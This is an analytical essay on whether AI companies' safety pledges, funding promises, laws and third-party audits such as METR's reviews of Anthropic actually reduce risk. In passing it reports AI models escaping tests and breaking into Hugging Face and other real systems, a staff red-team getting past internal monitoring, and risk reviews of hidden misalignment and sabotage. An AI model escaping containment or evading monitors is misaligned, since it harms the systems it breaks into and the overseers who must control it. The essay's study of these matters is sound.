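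In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would report further. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general release of new frontier models on 30 November. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay the same day. The threshold does not automatically require either measure. The promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a large lead or strong evidence that its rivals are well protected.

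### Did the promise ever secure anything?

Critics think Anthropic got public credit for restraint and then abandoned that restraint when it became expensive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, writes that the company's safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on". *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained.

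*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But the post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. This supports the charge of over-crediting, because if many readers took a revisable plan for a binding promise, they credited it with more risk reduction than it could guarantee, even if Anthropic's wording was accurate.

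*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how far Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its promises. There is some evidence that it did benefit, since Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Nobody has counted how many joined because of the pause pledge, but any who did helped build more capable models in return for a protection that no longer exists.

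Defenders also argue that permanent rules set in 2023 would have been wrong, and the record supports them on the details. Anthropic first tried to test with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but found that its methods could not measure it reliably. It decided that the self-copying abilities it had first worried about did not justify stronger safeguards. It has revised or clarified its definition of accelerated research several times and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

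However, bad thresholds are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, not to drop the promise to stop when a company crosses a good one. Anthropic justifies dropping the promise with the argument about rivals, but it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". The change is an improvement if a lone pause would leave the world less safe, but a loss if a pause by a leading developer would slow the others or push governments to act.

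The framework has still achieved something. In 2024, Anthropic described the classifiers, monitoring and access controls it planned for models that could help with weapons, and it now uses protections of this kind. Anthropic says the framework forced it to do this work. It might have done some of it anyway, since a company selling to businesses and governments has its own reasons to prevent misuse. The achievement ratio is therefore probably well above zero for building safeguards, and close to zero so far for the unconditional pause, which Anthropic withdrew without using.

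### What California's law makes binding

If frameworks became law, a company could no longer drop its promises at will. GovAI reports that frameworks served as a foundation for California's 2025 law SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

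SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| What the law requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Which thresholds and safeguards to include |
| Publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons | Whether to weaken the framework |
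| Publish a report with each new frontier model | How much risk is acceptable |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | Whether to pause afterwards |

The law also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rules on frameworks. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size.

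SB 53 therefore makes it illegal to break a framework secretly, but not to weaken it openly. The law may not cover the document that the public came to trust. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, including those under the EU's code of practice, and keeps practices that go beyond the law in its older framework. The most ambitious promises could then remain voluntary, although the ban on false statements might still apply to them.

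Companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can word the requirements loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

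A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it will exclude many alarming events.

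California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so that part of the case presumably depends on other laws.

The defenders' claim about law is therefore true but limited. Frameworks gave legislators a ready-made model, and a company that ignores its published framework now risks a penalty. But frameworks may also have encouraged legislators to settle for weaker laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 too. Lobbying alone could explain both the veto and the weakening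 of SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The break-in seems to have changed the company's position, which three years of voluntary frameworks had not done.

### Insurance against reversal

Carbon programmes expect some reductions to fail. A forest project typically has to put a share of its credits into a common buffer pool instead of selling them. If 100 projects each set aside 150 credits, the pool can cover the loss of 15,000 tonnes. When a fire releases carbon that a buyer has already counted, the registry cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne released.

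This insurance can be inadequate. Grayson Badgley and other researchers estimated in 2022 that wildfires had, in less than ten years, used up nearly all the credits California had set aside for a century of fire risk. But the programme does recognise the loss and has a way to cover it. California also treats deliberate reversals differently from accidents, requiring an owner who chooses to log a credited forest to replace the lost credits.

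A company that weakens its own framework does so deliberately, like a forest owner who logs rather than one whose forest burns. None of the three frameworks requires the company to make up for the lost protection. Anthropic comes closest in its rules on weapons, where it may change the details but promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time", which works like a duty to replace any protection it removes. However, the board can amend this promise too, after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

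A buffer pool would be hard to copy because there is no stock of spare AI safety to cancel, but a notice period would be easier. A company could promise that any weaker rule will apply only to models whose training begins at least six months after it publishes the change. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but it could not relax a security standard eight days before having to meet it.

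## Funding pledges: OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, and grants to outside researchers

A pledge of money or computing power should be easier to check than a safety framework because it includes a number. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

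"Compute" is the processing power of the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that train and run AI models. Alignment researchers need it for experiments, and inside an AI company they compete with product teams for it. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

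### What "secured to date" means

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later did not count. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases.

A letter from US senator Elizabeth Warren lists OpenAI's later commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier.

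The wording of a pledge matters a lot. Suppose a company's chips do 100 units of work in the first year of the pledge, and that amount triples each year. Over four years, the chips do 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units of work.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 800 | 20% | 20% |
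| 20% of the first year's total, every year | 80 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 20% of the first year's total, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The first reading is worth 40 times as much as the last. OpenAI's wording rules out the first, but even the team didn't know which of the others applied. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never said whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

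If the company in the example delivers 20 units, its achievement ratio, measured in computing power rather than risk, is 0.025 on the first reading, 0.25 on the second and 1 on the last. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power gave it too much credit, though the exact wording was public. Pledging a fixed amount is also defensible, since OpenAI could not know in 2023 how many chips it would later be able to afford.

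### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it a far smaller share of the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra GPUs. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

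Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would absorb the team into its broader research.

According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI presented spreading its safety researchers across other teams as better than keeping them in a separate one. The argument has some merit, because a safety method is more likely to reach a product if its inventors work beside the people who train the models. But the change also made the pledge harder to check, since there was no longer a single team whose computing budget anyone could compare with the promised 20%.

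Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike's public account fits theirs. The sources were well placed to know what their own team received, but less so what the rest of the company spent on safety.

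OpenAI's defence relies on that gap. In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman asking whether the company would honour its 20% pledge and, if not, what share it was spending on safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would honour the pledge, NDTV reports, and Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The reply gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far.

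The original announcement partly supports this. It described the team as OpenAI's main research bet but added that the company expected "many teams to contribute". However, the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than safety, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making models like ChatGPT safer. If the company now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it is taking credit for something it was doing before the pledge.

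The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise, and its growth makes this much easier. In the example above, 20 units are a fifth of the company's computing power in the first year and less than a hundredth in the fourth. A company that grows this fast could meet its target without giving safety research priority. The researchers would also have had less computing power in the early years, when more might have improved the methods that later models depend on.

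OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has since estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model). This sounds similar to the pledge, but it is a share of the monitored compute, not of all OpenAI's computing power. If the monitored work used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would use the equivalent of 6%. OpenAI might argue that some of this counts towards the pledge, but the paper gives no figure for alignment research.

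The pledge may also have displaced some safety work. The announcement advertised jobs and urged machine learning experts to switch to alignment. A researcher who chose OpenAI over a university because of the promised computing power, and then could not get that power, may have achieved less than they would have at the university. Nobody has counted such cases. But the pledge also gave journalists and senators a specific number to ask about.

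### Grants to outside researchers

Once a university or nonprofit has received a grant, the funder can't redirect the money to a product launch. AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, have announced several such grants.

| Grant or pledge | Sum | Period | Size for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | More than $10 million | No end date | About 0.02% of research and development spending in 2023 at Alphabet, Google's parent company |
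| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million | One programme | 0.1% of the $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest in OpenAI that year |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, February 2026 | $7.5 million | One grant | 0.015% of OpenAI's expected spending on computing in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, for health and "AI resilience" | No deadline | Half of OpenAI's expected spending on computing in 2026 |

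The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, and the UK's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project. The comparisons for 2026 use $50 billion as OpenAI's projected compute spending. AI Usage Global's *OpenAI Projects $50 Billion Compute Spend for 2026* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave that figure in court.

These are promised sums, and researchers may receive much less, as happened with the 20% pledge. The Foundation's $25 billion pledge is the hardest to assess because the Foundation set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money between medicine and AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across several causes. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when the company whose risks it wants to reduce is doing well.

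The other three sums are tiny compared with their donors' budgets, but what they achieve doesn't depend on how much a donor such as Alphabet spends on data centres. At $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would pay 50 people for a year, twice as many as the Superalignment team had when OpenAI disbanded it.

The ratio is more useful for judging the donor. A company that donates the equivalent of 0.015% of its computing bill has made no real sacrifice, so the gift is weak evidence that it takes the risk seriously. The ratio also matters for research that needs as much computing power as the companies use. On Brockman's figure, $7.5 million would pay for about 80 minutes of OpenAI's computing.

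### Would the donor have spent the money anyway?

Companies have commercial reasons to fund some safety research. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell, so a company would probably pay to fix those faults without a pledge. It has less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might hide its aims, or for research whose results could embarrass the company. Grants for this research are more likely to be additional.

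The best evidence would be the donor's safety budgets over several years before and after the pledge. Suppose a company spent $20 million on outside research last year and had planned to spend $25 million this year. If it announces a $10 million fund and spends $27 million in total, the pledge added $2 million to planned spending.

AIwire reported that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the Superalignment team. The new team may still have increased OpenAI's total alignment staff, but an outsider who counted every member as an addition would have overestimated the increase.

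### Did it displace other funders?

A philanthropist who hears that AI companies are now funding safety research may decide to give elsewhere. If a company gives $10 million and other donors withdraw $4 million from the field, the field gains $6 million. If those donors instead move the $4 million to a neglected safety project, the field still gains the full $10 million, but $4 million of that gain goes to a project the company didn't choose.

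The AI Safety Fund has a simpler version of this problem. Its total included money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also from philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt backed both this fund and OpenAI's Fast Grants. Tallinn was already a major donor to AI safety. Crediting the companies with the full sum therefore means counting other donors' money, some of which might have gone to safety research anyway.

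OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project looks better on this test. The fund already existed, so extra money could go to good applications it would otherwise have turned down. If governments and other donors did not cut their own contributions, the grant should have led to research that would not have happened without it.

If there are too few qualified researchers, a new grant mostly moves people between safety projects or raises their pay. New people are more likely to train for the field the longer a donor commits to funding it, which is an argument for giving steadily over several years.

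### Did it buy safety or capability?

A grant can pay for research that would not otherwise have happened and still mostly make models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They use "safetywashing" more narrowly than most critics do, to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

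They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then calculated a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the dimension along which the models differ most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings match exactly, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

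| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
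| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did.

This is an additionality problem in which the baseline is the ordinary growth of capability. Suppose a model scores 60 on TruthfulQA, and next year's larger model would score 75 without any safety work. If a funded project raises the new model's score to 78, the project has added 3 points. The other 15 points of improvement are still useful, but they would have come without it.

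A highly correlated benchmark can still be useful to a researcher who tests a safety technique on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, but it can show which of two methods makes the *same* model better calibrated.

Their criticism of research on "scalable oversight", or supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, is also less convincing than the numbers make it seem. QuALITY is a reading test, so more capable models do better on it. Researchers use it because hard questions let them study whether a weaker supervisor can get correct answers from a stronger model. The correlation can't show whether the method of supervision works, which is what matters.

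The models are also old, with Llama 3 among the most capable, so the exact correlations may not hold for 2026 models. In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, an attempt at the kind of benchmark Ren and colleagues wanted. It records a model's answer to a neutral question, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest. A donor who wants to fund safety rather than capability can therefore ask applicants for a measure that does not improve just because models get larger.

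### Audited disclosure of computing power

OpenAI and its former staff could argue about the 20% because outsiders had no way to see how the company used its chips. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a system called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company would:

- log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long
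- convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100
- sort the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers
- publish the share in each category, which an independent auditor would verify

The United Nations (2025) also considers it possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much computing power a developer has and how the developer allocates it.

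Larsen and Dean mainly want to slow AI development. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by about a year. The same disclosures would also make safety pledges much easier to check. The shares below are from their example, and the last column lists ways a company might exploit each category.

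| Category | Example share | How a company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | Move experiments out by calling them alignment work |
| Serving customers | 19% | Train new models on the resulting conversations |
| Idle chips | 7% | Report working chips as idle |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | Include filters that mainly improve the product |
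| Other research and development | 4% | Use the results to improve the next model |

The proposal already deals with some of these. For example, companies would have to report separately any customer use that feeds back into training.

If OpenAI had published such figures every quarter from July 2023, anyone could have checked whether alignment research was getting close to a fifth of its computing power. A rise in that share after the announcement would have been some evidence of additionality, and the other categories would have shown where the extra computing power came from. If computing power for safety research had doubled while computing power for misuse checks fell by the same amount, the company would only have moved resources from one kind of safety work to another.

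To check the pledge, outsiders would have needed the total computing power as well as the percentage given to alignment, because the pledge was a share of a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the company uses 2,700 units in its fourth year. Giving alignment 4% of that would take 108 units, more than the 80 it had promised over all four years on the second reading. The company could then truthfully report that it had exceeded its pledge, even though 96% of that year's computing power went to other things.

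Deciding what counts as safety work rather than capabilities work would probably cause the most trouble. Larsen and Dean count any computing that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Much of the Superalignment team's programme might not count as safety work under that rule, because its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety and alignment research.

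A strict boundary between safety and capabilities research makes relabelling harder, but under a cap it would also penalise useful safety work that happens to make models more capable. A looser one would let a company count much of its ordinary product research as safety. Larsen and Dean say they have no crisp definition and are not very confident in the details. They think the exact line matters little as long as nothing outside the capabilities category can improve capabilities much. That standard is reasonable for slowing AI down, but a funding pledge must also distinguish safety research from other research that does not improve capabilities.

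Companies could also move work to places that the disclosures do not cover, such as a partner's data centre, or shift chips between their own models. If a company cuts one model's GPU allocation by 60% but gives 85% of the freed chips to its other models, the net reduction is only 9% of the first model's original allocation. The shift might still reduce risk if the other models were less dangerous, but a company that disclosed only the first model's figure would seem to have slowed down far more than it had.

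## Third-party audits: what an outside review does and does not establish

Larsen and Dean's plan for disclosing computing power depends on an independent auditor, as do many other plans for holding AI companies to their promises. But a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a company's claims, does not reduce risk by itself. When an auditor finds a security hole, risk falls only if the company fixes it or if someone with power over the company, such as a regulator or a large customer, makes it act.

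For that to happen, an audit has to get through five steps:

1. Access. The auditor sees the evidence that would reveal a problem.
2. Method. The auditor's tests could detect the problem if it existed.
3. Finding. The auditor reports what the evidence shows, even if the company won't like it.
4. Publication. People outside the company learn enough to judge the finding.
5. Consequence. The company changes what it does, or others change what they allow.

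A company that expects an audit may fix problems beforehand. An audit that prompts no changes, before or after, reduces no risk, so its achievement ratio is zero however good the auditors' work is. It can still displace other protections if a regulator treats "independently reviewed" as a reason not to do its own review.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The best-documented audits of an AI company are METR's reviews of Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models posed. One part covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with its own aims could do great damage. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

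In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its argument on three main claims: that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if a model did misbehave.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that catastrophic risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

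This is a finding about additionality. If the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk would have been low even if Anthropic had done much less to prevent one. A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose a catastrophe needs three things: the model attempts something catastrophic (probability *m*), it is capable enough to succeed if nothing stops it (*c*), and the safeguards fail (*f*). The risk is then

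*m* × *c* × *f*

| Invented example | *m* | *c* | *f* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no protections | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Weak model, with alignment training and safeguards | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| Stronger model, same training and safeguards | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% |

A company could truthfully call the risk low in either of the first two rows. The protections in the second row remove nine tenths of the risk, but the risk was already very low without them. In the third row, the company has kept every promise, but the risk is 200 times as high as in the second.

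METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities are limited, so its agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic's protections work, though it doesn't show that they fail. The agreement will also become outdated as the models improve, because its main reason will no longer hold. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic will probably overestimate how much the safeguards contributed.

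Models' limitations are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. By August, models scored so close to the top on Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

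### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who relied on the public version therefore probably overrated the monitoring, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

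METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

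The main finding was a difference between the public and private versions of the same document. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

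The public wording was true, because 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and Anthropic's strictest threshold is roughly a doubling. METR thought the August report had understated the acceleration. It suspected that the July models had already met the threshold, but still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from them was low.

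METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

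Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is serious, because publishing methods for faster AI research could create more risk than the audit removes. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions cover the evidence a sceptic would most want to see, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would really help other developers.

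Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for a different standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. Publication would also make it easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. By that standard, the November assessment did well at producing evidence but badly at publishing it, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

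### What Anthropic changed

METR's reviews have most clearly affected Anthropic's documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic then sent METR a revised text, and METR expected the public version to be consistent with it. Much the same happened in May, after METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

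Correcting a report makes it less misleading, which limits the harm from over-crediting. The correction makes a model safer only if the people making it notice a real safety gap and close it.

Attacking a company's defences is a more direct kind of audit. METR's *Updates* describe a March 2026 test in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can fix a vulnerability much more easily than a doubtful argument about a model's hidden aims. If Anthropic fixed these, the audit reduced risk, and someone could confirm this by repeating the attack.

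On 31 August, Anthropic described changes it had made after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. An independent review by METR cannot have caused those changes, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the review only as a plan.

The timing is more suggestive of influence for the threshold on automated research. Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold, METR published its assessment on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR had been questioning Anthropic's staff since August, so the audit could have influenced both the warning and the announcement, or neither.

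Some of this uncertainty would be easy to remove. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) recommended better incident tracking, additional tests and filtering of training data. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, publishes a running list of its recommendations and whether each agency has acted on them. A similar list for Anthropic would show how often an audit reached the fifth step, although the company might have made some of the changes anyway.

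### How independent is METR?

A forest developer pays its carbon auditor, but METR accepts no cash from Anthropic or any other AI company. It does accept free use of the companies' models for research. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile essay by Gyges (2026), argues that this isn't enough. The free use is worth a lot of money. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

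People also move between Anthropic and METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was about to join METR because competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. A reviewer who has just left a company knows where to look for problems, but may also be harder on the former employer or easier on former colleagues.

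Gyges has no evidence that friendship or funding changed any of METR's findings, and METR has published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low in at least three reviews, which may be because the risk was low. To find out whether friendship or funding makes METR lenient, a second team with no such ties would have to examine the same evidence. Economists have run nearly the same test on factory auditors.

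### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what would happen if factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

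The experiment covered 473 factories and ran for two years. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat some of the measurements, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

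Back-checks under the old system found that 59% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors were making up numbers rather than measuring badly.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts. Because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system, differences between the two groups of factories are unlikely to explain the drop in pollution.

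The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The fixed fee may also have helped simply by covering the cost of a proper measurement. And honest auditing worked in a place where the law already set a numerical limit, anyone with the right equipment could measure a chimney's emissions, and the regulator could close a factory.

In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat. Compliance rose only slightly. They suspect that the additional inspections, which were random, caught fewer extreme polluters than inspectors found when they chose their own targets. More auditing therefore does not guarantee less pollution, even when the auditors work for the government.

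### Why auditors did not stop bad carbon credits

Every credit in the studies of over-crediting came from a project that had passed an outside audit. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese consider why audits fail to prevent over-crediting. Developers select and pay the auditors, and research in other fields shows that this arrangement biases an auditor's judgement. The bias need not be deliberate, since an auditor who depends on a client can sincerely give that client the benefit of the doubt.

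Carbon auditing also takes more judgment than the Gujarat audits, in which an auditor measures what comes out of a chimney. A carbon auditor has to decide whether a forecast of deforestation is reasonable, and two honest experts could disagree. The auditor may also check only whether the developer followed an approved method. If that method lets developers choose a baseline that exaggerates their reductions, even an honest auditor will approve too many credits.

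An audit of an AI company is closer to the carbon case, because there is no agreed limit for misalignment and no reliable instrument for measuring it. Paying METR from a central fund would solve neither problem, and METR's doubts about method would remain even if it had no ties to Anthropic. Some parts of an audit are more like the chimney case, though. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it promised to run, or whether a monitoring system catches a planted attack.

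### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has the best-known law requiring outside audits of AI. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year and must publish a summary.

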